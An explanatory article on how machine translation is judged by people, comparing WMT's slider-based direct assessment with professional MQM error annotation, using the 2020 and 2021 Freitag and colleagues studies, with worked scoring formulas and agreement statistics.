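# Trained translators and error typologies in machine translation evaluation, and what they imply for grading reasoning errors

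## Two ways of judging a translation: one overall score or a list of errors

Machine translation evaluation measures how good a computer's translations are, usually to find out which of several systems translates best. A rater can give each translation one overall score, or an annotator can mark each error and label its type and severity, and a formula then turns those labels into a score. The choice can change the result. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators marked the errors in entries to a 2020 competition. All the human translations scored better than every machine's, which had not been the case with the competition's own overall scores. Anyone who grades the step-by-step reasoning of language models faces a similar choice between giving the whole argument one overall score and classifying each of its faulty steps.

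The competition was part of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which began as a workshop in 2006 and kept the initials. Each year the organisers release new source texts, research groups and companies submit their systems' translations, and people rate them. *Findings of the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT20)* (Barrault, Biesialska and colleagues, 2020) reports that the main task that year covered 22 translation directions and consisted mostly of news stories. Raters work through the texts in segments, which are usually single sentences. In 2020, however, the English texts for translation into German, Czech and Chinese came in short paragraphs, 70% of which were one sentence long. The organisers also commission human reference translations of the test texts and often have them rated alongside the machine translations.

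Evaluation needs human raters because a sentence has many good translations, and nobody can list them all in advance. Automatic metrics mostly compare the machine's output with a reference translation, which works badly when two good translations share few words. The metrics themselves also have to be checked against human ratings, and since 2008 WMT has run a second competition that ranks metrics by how closely they match those ratings. So if the human ratings are poor, the wrong systems win, and researchers then adopt the metrics that best reproduce the raters' mistakes.

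### Direct assessment

From 2017, WMT's official method was direct assessment (DA). The rater sees a translated segment next to another text and uses a slider to rate, from 0 to 100, how adequately the translation expresses that text's meaning.

Raters can compare a translation with the original, which requires knowing both languages, or with a reference translation in the same language. WMT's organisers want people to rate translations into their native language. They have many volunteers who are native speakers of German or Czech with good English, but few native English speakers who are fluent in those languages. In 2020, therefore, researchers and hired translators rated English–German output against the English source, while crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who did not need to know Chinese, rated Chinese–English output against an English reference.

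Another advantage of rating against the source is that the reference translation can be one of the entries. Rating against a reference may also introduce bias, because a correct translation with different wording may look wrong. Barrault and colleagues cite earlier work that found no significant bias of this kind, but Freitag and colleagues cite other researchers who worry about it.

Crowd workers are anonymous, and some of them click at random, so the organisers hide test items in each batch of about 100 segments. The most important test items are damaged translations, which a program makes by replacing a phrase in a system's output with a phrase of the same length, picked at random from the reference translations. It replaces four words in a sentence of 9 to 15 words and about a quarter of the words in a sentence of more than 20. If a worker does not score the damaged versions significantly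 lower than the intact ones (p < 0.05 on a paired test), the organisers discard all of that worker's scores.

Most workers fail the filter. Of the 878 who rated Chinese–English translations in 2020, 178 (20%) passed. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025) used the same kind of filter on German–English translations, and 42 of 225 workers passed in the text-only part of the study. To check the researchers and translators who rated English–German translations, the WMT organisers used only damaged items, about 12 in every 100 segments.

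This filter is good at catching people who are not reading. It is much weaker evidence that the fifth who pass would notice one wrong word in an otherwise smooth sentence, because the damage is so large. In a twelve-word sentence, four words are unrelated to the original.

Next comes a correction for temperament. Some raters are generous and some are harsh, and some use the whole slider while others stay near the middle. The organisers therefore convert each raw score x into a standardised score, or z-score:

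z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average of all the scores this rater gave, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Suppose a generous rater averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10 and gives a segment 85. A harsh rater averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20 and gives the same segment 70. Both scores become 0.5, because each is half a standard deviation above that rater's average.

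Finally, the organisers average the z-scores for each segment, then across segments for each system. Standardising can change the ranking. Among the Chinese–English systems of 2020, DeepMind's had the highest raw average, 78.0, but came sixth on z-scores, while VolcTrans, with a raw average of 77.5, came first. The organisers then apply a significance test (the Wilcoxon rank-sum test), and systems whose scores do not differ significantly share a place.

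These averages are based on only part of the test set. After quality control, Freitag and colleagues counted an average of 0.47 ratings per segment for English–German and 0.86 for Chinese–English, so many segments had no rating. The rated documents also differed from system to system.

A direct assessment (DA) also doesn't record the rater's reasons. A score of 70 may come from a rater who noticed a serious mistranslation but gave it little weight, or from one who overlooked it and disliked the style. DA raters aren't asked to mark errors, so claims that they "miss" errors are always inferences from their scores.

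### How WMT came to use a single number

WMT has changed its method several times. In the first campaign, in 2006, the participants themselves rated translations on five-point scales for adequacy (whether the translation carries the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads well). The American ALPAC report of 1966 had already proposed a similar division between "fidelity" and "intelligibility". From 2008 to 2016 the official method was relative ranking, in which raters ordered competing translations of the same text.

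Two findings then favoured the slider. In 2013 Yvette Graham and others reported that raters were more consistent on a continuous scale than on a five-point one. In the 2016 campaign, fluency scores matched adequacy scores so closely that a single question seemed enough. The organisers also ran ranking and direct assessment side by side that year, and the two methods ordered the systems similarly. Direct assessment was easier to scale up because the work grows in proportion to the number of systems, while the number of possible pairs to rank grows much faster. It also allowed the quality filter for crowd workers.

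That 2016 comparison set one quick overall judgement against another, so it could show that the two were consistent, but not that either reflected the errors a careful translator would find. This may not have mattered much when most machine translation was visibly bad. Freitag and colleagues argue that it began to matter as quality rose, because the remaining differences between systems were small enough to be hidden by rater noise.

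The organisers also made smaller changes. In 2018 they first tried rating against the source, for English–Czech, and in 2019, after critics objected to rating isolated sentences, they began showing raters the surrounding document. In 2020, English–German raters saw the whole document on one screen and could go back and revise a score, while Chinese–English raters saw one segment per screen and then the entire document.

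Since then WMT has shifted towards professional translators and, more recently, towards a hybrid method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors and grade the severity of each, without sorting them into categories, and then give an overall score. WMT plans to use an ESA-based protocol again in 2026.

Google's scalar quality metric (SQM) is another single-score method. Raters give a translation a score from 0 to 6, with descriptions provided for the even numbers. A 6 means perfect meaning and grammar, and a 4 means the translation keeps most of the meaning but may have a few grammar mistakes. A 2 means it keeps some of the meaning but loses significant parts, and a 0 means it is nonsense. Raters see the whole document's source and translation in a scrollable table. Freitag and colleagues ran SQM once with crowd workers (cSQM) and once with professional translators (pSQM).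 Both groups used the same scale, so comparing their scores shows what difference the professionals make.

### Marking errors: the MQM framework

Freitag and colleagues at Google Research start from the idea that every overall score already rests on a list of errors in the rater's head. To produce one number, a rater has to find the errors, decide how much each one matters and add them up, all at once and probably in a hurry. The rater's weights may also be wrong for the purpose. For example, one person may punish a clumsy phrase more than a false statement. If the rater writes the list down, other people can check it and apply their own weights.

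The paper goes further and calls an explicit list of errors a "platinum standard" that contains everything needed to judge quality. This is more an assumption of the method than a finding. A list contains only the errors the annotator noticed, and it gives no credit for a translation that is better than correct.

The framework they adopted, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), came out of two EU-funded projects, QTLaunchPad and QT21, which ran between 2012 and 2018. MQM is a framework for building error typologies. It provides a hierarchy of standard terms for translation problems, which each user can shorten or extend to suit the job. Its scoring rules are suggestions. Two groups can therefore both say they "used MQM" but have different categories, severities and formulas, which matters when comparing studies.

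The version that Google built with the help of experienced translators has five main categories:

| Category | Sub-categories | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text | German *Chef* ("boss") becomes "chef" |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency, character encoding | "She have signed the contract" |
| Terminology | Inappropriate for context, inconsistent use | A medical leaflet has "sugar sickness" for diabetes |
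| Style | Awkward | "The contract will come to its ending in July" |
| Locale convention | Formats for addresses, currency, dates, names, telephone numbers and times | "31.07.2026" in a text for American readers |

There is also a category for anything else, and one for errors in the source text, which do not count against the translation.

An annotator reads the document in order, highlights each faulty stretch of text (an error span), and assigns it a category. For an omission, the annotator marks the source words that are missing from the translation. Two mistranslated words in one sentence count as two errors. If several problems fall on the same stretch of text, the annotator records only the most severe, and if they are equally severe, the one whose category comes first in the list, with accuracy ahead of fluency. The annotator judges each phrase in the context of the whole document,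 accepting one that seems odd alone but fits the document and marking one that would be fine elsewhere but is wrong here.

Each error also gets a severity, which is independent of its category:

- A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because the meaning changes significantly or because the error sits in a prominent place.
- A minor error does not mislead, but a reader would notice it, or it makes the text less clear or less pleasant.
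- A neutral mark records a personal preference and costs nothing.

Many versions of MQM have a further level, "critical", for errors that do disproportionate harm, but Google dropped it. Which errors are critical depends on how the translation will be used (a wrong dose in a medical text would be, for example), and Freitag and colleagues expected annotators of general news to disagree about whether an error was major or critical.

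Two rules cover very bad segments. First, an annotator marks at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe, so that a long segment doesn't get a huge penalty just for its length. This limit loses some information about the worst segments, because one with five major errors scores the same as one with nine. Second, if the text is too garbled to identify separate errors, or is unrelated to the source, the annotator marks the whole segment as a single "non-translation".

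### From marks to a score

Google's weighting gives 5 points for a major error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, 1 for any other minor error, and 25 for a non-translation. A segment's score is the sum of these points. It ranges from 0 (no errors) to 25, and lower is better.

Take a German sentence that means "The boss said the contract expires in July", and suppose that a system produces "The chef said the contract will come to its ending in July ." with a stray space before the full stop. One annotator marks a major mistranslation ("chef"), a minor awkward phrase ("come to its ending") and a minor punctuation error:

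5 + 1 + 0.1 = 6.1

A second annotator marks only "chef", for a score of 5. A third marks only the awkward phrase, for a score of 1. The segment's final score is the average of the three:

(6.1 + 5 + 1) / 3 ≈ 4.03

A system's score is then the average over all its segments. Nobody in this process ever gave the sentence an overall grade.

Where do the 5 and the 0.1 come from? The MQM standard itself recommends 1 for minor errors, 10 for major and 100 for critical. Freitag and colleagues kept the minor weight at 1, varied the major weight between 1 and 10, and looked for the values that gave the most stable ranking of systems. They did this by resampling. From the original test set they drew segments at random, with replacement, until they had a new test set; they repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often the new test set ranked the ten entries exactly as the full one did. They also checked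 whether the ranking matched the one from professional translators using SQM. These are the settings that they report:

| Major | Minor | Minor punctuation | Same ranking, English–German | Same ranking, Chinese–English | Matches pSQM ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 36% | 19% | Chinese–English only |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 24% | Both |
| 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 39% | 28% | Both |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 28% | 18% | Neither |
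| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 43% | 19% | Neither |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 33% | 21% | Neither |

The combination of 5, 1 and 0.1 is the most stable over the two language pairs together, although another setting is more stable on English–German alone. The test is strict, which makes the percentages look low. If two near-equal systems out of ten swap places, the whole ranking counts as different.

There were also practical reasons for the tiny punctuation weight. Minor punctuation errors are very common and often mechanical. For example, German puts the opening quotation mark at the foot of the line, and some systems get this wrong every time. At full weight, such an error could decide a ranking, even though a simple program could fix it. A punctuation error that changes the meaning counts for 5 points, like any other major error.

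Freitag and colleagues found that MQM and pSQM rank the systems in nearly the same order. They had chosen the MQM weights partly because the resulting ranking agreed with pSQM, so this match is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be. It is still evidence, since choosing between weights of 5 and 10 could not make two unrelated rankings match.

Unbabel, a translation company, uses MQM with a different formula. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, give it as:

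MQM = 100 × (1 − (10 × critical + 5 × major + minor) / tokens)

The words "critical", "major" and "minor" stand for the number of errors of each severity, and tokens are, roughly, the words and punctuation marks of the segment. For a segment of 20 tokens with one major and two minor errors the penalty is 5 + 2 = 7, and the score is:

100 × (1 − 7/20) = 65

Here higher is better, and 100 is perfect. The formula keeps the critical level that Google dropped, treats all categories alike, and sets no limit on the number of errors. It also divides by length, so if the same three errors occur in a segment of 40 tokens, Unbabel's score rises to 82.5, while Google's penalty stays at 7 (provided that neither minor error is one of punctuation). Which is fairer depends on the purpose. Someone estimating the cost of correcting a large text cares about errors per word, but a false statement misinforms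 the reader however long the paragraph around it is. Unbabel's scale also has no floor, so one critical error in a segment of five tokens gives a score of −100.

### Comparing methods and comparing raters

Agreement between the two methods can be measured at two levels. A system-level comparison tests whether both methods rank the systems in the same order by average score. A segment-level comparison tests whether they agree about individual segments.

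Both comparisons usually work through pairs. Ten systems make 45 pairs. Suppose that two methods agree on which system is better in 36 of them and disagree in 9. The pairwise accuracy, which WMT's metrics competition adopted in 2021, is 36/45, or 0.8. Another common measure, Kendall's tau, subtracts the disagreements from the agreements before dividing:

(36 − 9) / 45 = 0.6

Tau is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

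Agreement is nearly always higher for systems than for segments, because averaging over hundreds of segments cancels out much of the noise in single ratings. Even pSQM and MQM, which largely agree on the order of systems, have a tau of only about 0.5 on segments. In its segment-level comparisons, WMT therefore ignored any pair of translations whose raw direct assessment scores differed by less than 25 points out of 100, because it considered smaller differences too unreliable to show which translation was better. A method can be good enough for picking the best system and still be a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is right. Grading a single translation or a single argument requires a method that is reliable for individual items.

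Inter-annotator agreement is how similar the results are when two people judge the same text. For simple labels, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people choose the same label 80% of the time and would match 50% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. But kappa needs distinct categories, so slider scores of 71 and 73 would count as different labels even though the raters have not meaningfully disagreed. Barrault and colleagues therefore do not report kappa for direct assessment. They rely instead on the damaged translations and on whether a worker gives the same translation similar scores twice. Of the 178 Chinese–English workers who passed the main filter, 158 also showed no significant difference on the repeats. The repeats measure each worker's own consistency rather than agreement between workers.

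MQM has the opposite difficulty. An annotation is a list of any length whose items each have a place, a category and a severity, so two annotations can be "the same" in several ways. Freitag and colleagues simplified the comparison by converting each annotator's marks into a score and sorting the scores into seven bins: one for exactly 0, one for above 0 up to 5, one for above 5 up to 10, and so on. Two annotators agree on a segment if their scores fall into the same bin. On this measure, professionals who marked errors agreed with each other more than professionals who gave SQM scores.

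The three annotators scored the sentence about the chef 6.1, 5 and 1. By this measure, the second and third agree because their scores fall into the same bin, though the second marked only the mistranslation and the third only the awkward phrase. The first and second count as disagreeing, though both caught the one serious error. Agreement on scores is good enough for ranking systems, but it doesn't show that annotators found the same errors.

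A common way to compare the marks themselves is the F1 score. If one annotator highlights four words, another highlights six, and three words are in both sets, F1 is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two counts, or 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. On MQM data from WMT's 2023 test set, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 of at most 0.51 between error spans from different rounds of human annotation.

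Some of this disagreement is over boundaries, as when one person highlights only a noun and another includes the article, and some is over whether there is an error at all. Pairwise F1 doesn't separate the two or correct for chance agreement. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore also uses Krippendorff's unitized alpha, a coefficient designed for tasks in which annotators decide where each unit begins and ends. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

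## The case for trained professionals with an error typology

Freitag and colleagues warn that annotators can base an overall score on a partial analysis. Having to list the errors makes annotators search for them, so the argument for marking errors holds even when two annotators highlight different words.

Google's annotators were professional translators who had used MQM before, and all were native speakers of the target language. Freitag and colleagues explain in the study's preprint that they kept the instructions short for this reason. They could have written rules for awkward cases, such as whether "1 inch" should become "1 Zoll", "1 cm" or "2.54 cm" in German, but they left these to the annotators' judgement. So "trained" here means experienced in translation and familiar with MQM, rather than taught a long set of rules.

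Earlier studies cited by Freitag and colleagues had suggested that the choice of rater mattered. Sheila Castilho and others found in 2017 that crowd workers accept subtle errors more readily than professionals do. In 2020, Nitika Mathur and others had professionals re-rate some WMT entries and got a different ranking. But nobody had yet collected professional error marks on a whole WMT test set.

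### The 2020 translations, marked again

Freitag and colleagues chose ten translations of the WMT 2020 test set for each of two language pairs, English–German and Chinese–English. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones. The rest came from machine translation systems, including all of WMT's top-ranked systems and a few others for variety. The English–German test set had 1,418 segments in 130 documents, and the Chinese–English one had 2,000 segments in 155 documents.

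Six professionals marked the translations for each language pair, and three of them marked each segment with the whole document in view. The researchers rotated the documents through all 20 possible groups of three. Each annotator marked all ten translations of a document, in random order and without knowing where any of them came from, so a harsh annotator was equally harsh on every system. Each person marked about 7,000 segments for English–German or 10,000 for Chinese–English.

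WMT had used far more raters but obtained less than one usable rating per segment. Freitag and colleagues counted 115 researchers and translators who rated the German output and 219 crowd workers who rated the English output, though the WMT organisers reported that only 178 crowd workers passed the filter.

The table gives the human translations and some of the machine systems. WMT's ranks come from its standardised scores.

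| Language pair | Translation | WMT rank | MQM rank | MQM score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Human-B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| | Human-A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| | Human-P (paraphrase) | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
| | Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| | OPPO | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |
| | eTranslation | 9 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Chinese–English | Human-A | not scored | 1 | 3.43 |
| | Human-B | 9 (last) | 2 | 3.62 |
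| | VolcTrans | 1 | 3 | 5.03 |
| | DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 5.48 |

All five human translations beat every machine translation by a statistically significant margin. The order of the machines also differed from WMT's ranking. DiDi NLP fell from second to ninth, and eTranslation rose from ninth to sixth.

Freitag and colleagues report a low correlation between the WMT and MQM rankings for English–German and a negative one for Chinese–English. By the published averages, the two rankings agree on which translation is better in 29 of the 45 pairs formed by the ten English–German translations, a Kendall's tau of 0.29. Of the 45 pairs, 21 compare a human translation with a machine translation. The MQM annotators preferred the human translation in all 21, while WMT's raters preferred it in 12. In the other nine, WMT's raters placed all seven machine translations above Human-P and two, OPPO and Tohoku,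 just above Human-A. Both groups ranked Human-B first.

So for ordinary human translations into German, the gap between the methods is smaller than the headline result suggests. In Chinese–English, a single translation has even more influence. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores fall on a straight line, is about −0.7 for the nine translations that WMT scored, but about 0.3 without Human-B. The two methods agreed weakly about the machine translations, and the negative correlation comes from their complete disagreement about Human-B, a human translation.

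Linguists made Human-P by rewording existing German references as much as they could, with synonyms and different sentence structures, so it follows the English less closely. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easy to check, while professionals can see that a free translation is correct. They add that an annotator who has to highlight an error is less likely to mark a sentence down just for being unexpected.

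The first part of this explanation doesn't fit the raters. WMT's researchers and translators put Human-P last, while the crowd workers who used Google's 0-to-6 scale put it fifth. The point about highlighting is more plausible, because a rater with a vague feeling that a sentence has strayed from the source can lower a slider, but an annotator with the same feeling has nothing to mark. The professionals did find that the rewording made the translation worse. They gave Human-P nearly twice Human-B's error score and took off more than twice as many points for major errors.

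### Mistranslation makes most of the difference

Because every mark has a category, we can see which errors separated human translations from machine translations. These are the average penalty points per segment for the main categories. The human columns combine Human-A and Human-B and exclude the paraphrase.

| Category | English–German, human | English–German, machine | Chinese–English, human | Chinese–English, machine |
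|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.296 | 1.285 | 1.687 | 3.218 |
| Omission | 0.070 | 0.091 | 0.646 | 0.505 |
| Addition | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| Grammar | 0.097 | 0.224 | 0.381 | 0.442 |
| Awkward style | 0.146 | 0.299 | 0.122 | 0.182 |
| Non-translation | 0.003 | 0.083 | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| All categories | 0.829 | 2.408 | 3.525 | 5.327 |

In English–German, machines lost 4.3 times as many points to mistranslation as human translators did, and mistranslation accounted for 63% of the total gap between them. In Chinese–English the ratio was only 1.9, but mistranslation accounted for 85% of the gap, and badly formatted names for most of the rest. Segments too garbled to mark were rare, though in English–German machines lost about 28 times as many points to them as human translators did.

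Human translators added more material that wasn't in the source than machines did. In Chinese–English they also left out more and made more spelling errors. Freitag and colleagues suggest that a translator may add a few words to make a sentence flow or help the reader, and that these additions can be accurate in context. If so, the typology counts some good translation as error, and the true gap between people and machines is slightly larger than the difference in scores.

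A fifth of all marks in English–German were for punctuation, but the minor ones counted for only 0.1 points each and hardly affected the totals. The machines lost 0.039 points per segment to punctuation. Only 12% of the English–German marks were for major errors, against 47% of the Chinese–English ones.

A system's rank barely changes if only major errors count, or only accuracy errors. This strengthens the result, because the ranking doesn't depend on how annotators judged punctuation and style. But it also means that the fine categories contributed little to the ranking. They are more useful for diagnosis. For example, the Tohoku system was average in fluency but outstanding in accuracy, while eTranslation read very well but mistranslated more. A developer would want to know that, and couldn't learn it from a slider score or a bare count of errors.

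The gap was also uneven across texts. Human translations into German scored around 1 on nearly every document, or one minor error per segment. Machine translations scored close to that on some documents and much worse on others, and all the systems tended to do badly on the same ones. In Chinese–English, the human scores varied across documents much as the mach scores did. Freitag and colleagues at first suspected that the human translators had corrected machine output, but found that they had not. They think the source texts may explain the variation, since many came from Chinese government news pages whose formal style is hard to put into English.

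### Finer distinctions, but also more ratings

MQM produced about twice as many statistically significant differences between systems as WMT's ratings did, in both language pairs. But some of the improvement must come from the amount of data, since a larger sample yields more significant differences with any method. MQM had three ratings per segment, while WMT averaged 0.47 for English–German and 0.86 for Chinese–English.

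In a simulation reported in the preprint, Freitag and colleagues drew smaller samples from their own MQM data and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full data. To reach an expected Kendall's tau of 0.9, they needed 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. WMT had collected roughly 670 and 1,720 per system, or 0.47 and 0.86 per segment. The simulated samples also had the advantage over WMT's that the same segments were rated for every system. So if professional MQM annotators had marked as little as WMT's raters scored, their ranking would probably have been somewhat unreliable too. Marking errors is also slower, and in the study it cost three times as much as having professionals or crowd workers give scores on the 0-to-6 scale.

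So far we have assumed that the MQM marks are right. Automatic metrics offer a check that doesn't depend on that assumption. They calculate their scores from the texts, so a rater's hurry or bad mood can't affect them. If two groups of people disagree and most metrics' scores are closer to one group's, that is some reason to trust that group.

Most metrics sided with the MQM annotators. Over the machine systems alone, the metrics that competed at WMT 2020 had these average Kendall correlations, as Freitag and colleagues calculated them:

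| Language pair | With WMT's ratings | With MQM |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.436 | 0.637 |
| Chinese–English | 0.309 | 0.443 |

Almost every metric was also closer to the MQM ranking than WMT's human ratings were, so the paper concludes that good metrics can already outperform crowd workers. The samples are small, with only seven machine systems for English–German. On average, the correlations with MQM were statistically significant only for that language pair, and only on the Pearson measure.

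However, the metrics do not support the most striking MQM result, that human translations rank first. When Freitag and colleagues included the human translations in the ranking, the metrics' average correlation with MQM fell to 0.123 for English–German and 0.159 for Chinese–English, because the metrics did not rank those translations first. Someone who trusts MQM will see this as a weakness of the metrics, probably correctly, but then the metrics can't serve as independent evidence that the human translations deserved to rank first.

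Another exception is Chinese–English, where the simple baseline metrics, which mostly count words or letters shared with a reference, correlated better with WMT's ratings (0.514) than with MQM (0.343). Neither correlation is statistically significant. WMT's crowd workers also compared each translation with a reference, so they too may have rewarded wording that resembled it.

### The 2021 repeat

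The organisers of WMT's metrics competition reasoned that if some metrics were already better than the ratings meant to judge them, those ratings could no longer show which metric was best. For 2021 they therefore collected their own MQM ratings of news and TED talk translations, as Freitag and colleagues describe in their report on that year's results. Google supplied 14 professional translators for English–German and nine for Chinese–English. Unbabel supplied one experienced annotator for English–Russian and used its own error categories and scoring formula.

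WMT's translation competition also ran its usual direct assessment (DA) on the news texts, which allowed a second comparison. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the systems' DA and MQM scores.

| Language pair | DA raters | Machines only | With human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Researchers and translators, rating against the source | 0.485 | 0.347 |
| Chinese–English | Crowd workers, rating against a reference | 0.724 | 0.729 |
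| English–Russian | Researchers and translators, rating against the source | 0.959 | 0.950 |

For English–German and Chinese–English, the results repeated the 2020 pattern. In both, the MQM annotators ranked the best human translation first, while the DA raters ranked it third, behind two machine systems. For English–Russian, by contrast, both methods ranked the two human translations at the top, though in opposite order, and largely agreed on the machine systems.

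The crowd workers, who knew only the target language, agreed with the professionals better than the researchers and translators who rated English–German did, which is hard to explain if amateurs are simply unreliable. Raters of the same general kind also produced both the worst agreement and the best. Part of the reason may be that the Russian systems were easy to tell apart. On Unbabel's scale they ranged from 92.7 to 79.3, and 12 of the 16 automatic metrics in the comparison also reached a correlation above 0.9. One was BLEU, an old metric that counts word sequences shared with the reference. If BLEU can rank a group of systems correctly, careful annotation adds little to the ranking.

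The correlations are also too imprecise to justify reporting three decimal places. With eight machine systems, the usual approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.3 to 0.9 for English–German and 0.0 to 0.95 for Chinese–English, so the two correlations could easily be equal.

The organisers repeat in their summary the finding that most automatic metrics agree with MQM better than DA does, but their direct comparison supports this only for English–German, and only when human translations are excluded. Among machine systems alone, DA ranked 17th of 19 by agreement with MQM for English–German, third of 20 for Chinese–English and fifth of 17 for English–Russian. When human translations were included, it rose to sixth for English–German and first for English–Russian, and stayed third for Chinese–English. Most metrics were worse than DA's raters at recognising a good human translation.

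In 2022, WMT changed its own method to one known as DA+SQM. According to RicardoRei's *wmt-sqm-human-evaluation*, a public collection of the ratings, annotators still gave a score from 0 to 100 but now saw seven labelled marks along the slider, which helped make their scores more consistent.

### Human references that failed

In 2021 the MQM annotators did not always rate human translations above machine ones. For the Chinese–English TED talks, the only human reference had an error score of 5.52, equivalent to more than one major error per segment and worse than every machine system. The organisers checked some of the marked errors, agreed that the translation was bad, and commissioned a new one, which scored 0.42 and ranked first.

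The bad reference was probably the original English transcript rather than a translation from Chinese, because the talks were originally in English and volunteers translated the transcripts into Chinese. Some of the reference's "errors" may therefore be places where the Chinese translator departed from the transcript. The annotators would still have been right that the English did not match the Chinese.

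The faulty reference also made the metrics less accurate. With the original reference, they ranked the better of two systems higher 42% of the time on average, which is worse than chance. With the replacement, the figure was 64%. BLEU's accuracy rose from 30% to 65%.

For the English–German news texts, Freitag and colleagues found problems with both original references. One, ref-A, scored 1.22 and ranked below two machine systems. The other closely resembled the output of a system called Online-W and was most likely a corrected version of it. Microsoft and Google paid for two new references, which scored 0.48 and 0.52 and ranked first and second.

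These cases are good evidence that the annotators were judging the text and not just recognising a human style. The argument risks being circular, though, because MQM's supporters count it as a success when MQM ranks a human translation first, and conclude that the translation was poor when MQM ranks one last. The organisers' spot checks help, although the organisers already knew the scores. The improvement in the metrics after the TED reference was replaced is better evidence, because it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reference.

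The DA raters also recognized that ref-A was poor. They ranked it ninth out of ten, even lower than the MQM annotators did, though they could not say what was wrong with it.

A good MQM score doesn't guarantee a useful reference either. In English–German, the metrics judged 86% of pairs correctly with the better of the two new references and 78% with the other, though the two references had almost the same MQM score. With the faulty ref-A, they judged 84% correctly. The organisers had no explanation for this. They also found that Google's and Unbabel's annotators agreed poorly on individual segments of the German TED talks, even though both groups ranked the human translation first.

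### Did the direct-assessment raters miss errors?

WMT's DA raters gave scores but marked no errors. People who cite these studies often say that these raters missed errors the professionals caught, but this is an inference from the scores.

Anyone can look for segments that have both a major error and a high DA score. RicardoRei's *wmt-da-human-evaluation* is a public dataset of WMT's DA scores for 41 language pairs, and Google has published its MQM marks. But a rater could have noticed the error and taken off only a few points, so such a segment would not prove that the rater had missed it.

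The system averages are more informative, because they make some explanations unlikely, such as that the DA raters noticed the same errors but weighed them differently. Human-P lost fewer points than any English–German machine to both major and minor errors, and it did better on both fluency and accuracy. It would have stayed ahead of the machines however a rater had weighed major errors against minor ones, or fluency against accuracy. For Chinese–English, Human-B lost slightly more points to minor errors than any other translation, 0.82 against 0.74 to 0.81. But a rater would have had to treat a minor error as many times worse than a major one to put Human-B last, because the machines lost far more points to major errors.

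Different criteria are also unlikely to explain the disagreement between the two groups. DA raters score how adequately a translation expresses the meaning, and accuracy errors determined the MQM ranking.

Chance is harder to rule out, because there were few ratings and each system's average came from different documents. It could explain many of the changes among the machines, whose scores were close, but it is a less convincing explanation for Human-P's fall from third place to last.

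Human-A has no WMT score for Chinese–English, presumably because it was the reference that the crowd workers compared translations with. An attentive rater who couldn't read Chinese might well have taken Human-B's choices for mistakes and preferred a machine translation worded more like Human-A's.

The two largest reversals, Human-P and Human-B, are both good translations that scored too low, which points to a different failure from the one people usually describe. The raters may have overlooked errors in the machine translations, seen errors in the human ones that weren't there, or both. Slider scores can't distinguish between these possibilities. Penalising correct but unfamiliar wording is a different problem from reading too quickly, and searching harder for errors would not necessarily fix it, but having to mark the wrong words and name what is wrong with them might help.

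## The case that professional skill and context made the difference

Later papers often credit the 2021 result to several causes at once. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a paper on meme translation, attributes the new rankings to "expert, context-aware MQM annotation", which combines the raters' expertise, the context they saw and the error-marking method they used. Researchers had already recommended professional raters and whole documents for judging strong systems in 2018, without asking anyone to list errors. If they were right, a translator who can read the whole article will also recognise the better translation when giving only an overall score.

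WMT's ratings can't test this, because so much differed between them and the MQM marks:

| | WMT, English–German | WMT, Chinese–English | MQM, both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 researchers and translators | 219 crowd workers | 6 professional translators per pair |
| Text to compare with | Source | Reference translation | Source |
| Context | Whole document on one screen | One segment at a time, then the document | Whole document |
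| Ratings per segment | 0.47 | 0.86 | 3 |
| Documents | Different for each system | Different for each system | Same for every system |
| Task | Score from 0 to 100 | Score from 0 to 100 | Mark, classify and grade errors |
| Experience with MQM | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |

For English–German, both groups read the source and saw the whole document, so context is an unlikely explanation there. For Chinese–English, every row differs.

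### Professionals with a plain scale

Freitag and colleagues also collected scores on Google's 0-to-6 scale, which let us separate some of the causes. One set, pSQM, came from six professionals per language pair who worked under nearly the same conditions as the MQM annotators. Three of them scored each segment, and none belonged to the MQM group, so nobody scored a translation after marking its errors. If listing errors made the difference, the pSQM scores should have been wrong in much the same way as WMT's.

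The professionals ranked all five human translations above every machine and put the systems in almost the same order as MQM. Crowd workers who used the same scale (cSQM), also with the source in view, did less well. The table shows how many pairs of translations each group put in the same order as MQM, based on the published averages. The last column shows the average lead of Human-A and Human-B over the machines, in points on the 0-to-6 scale.

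| Language pair | Raters | Ratings per segment | Pairs in MQM's order | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Crowd workers | 3 | 41 of 45 | 0.25 |
| English–German | Professionals | 3 | 44 of 45 | 1.35 |
| Chinese–English | Crowd workers | 1 | 27 of 45 | 0.05 |
| Chinese–English | Professionals | 3 | 44 of 45 | 0.34 |

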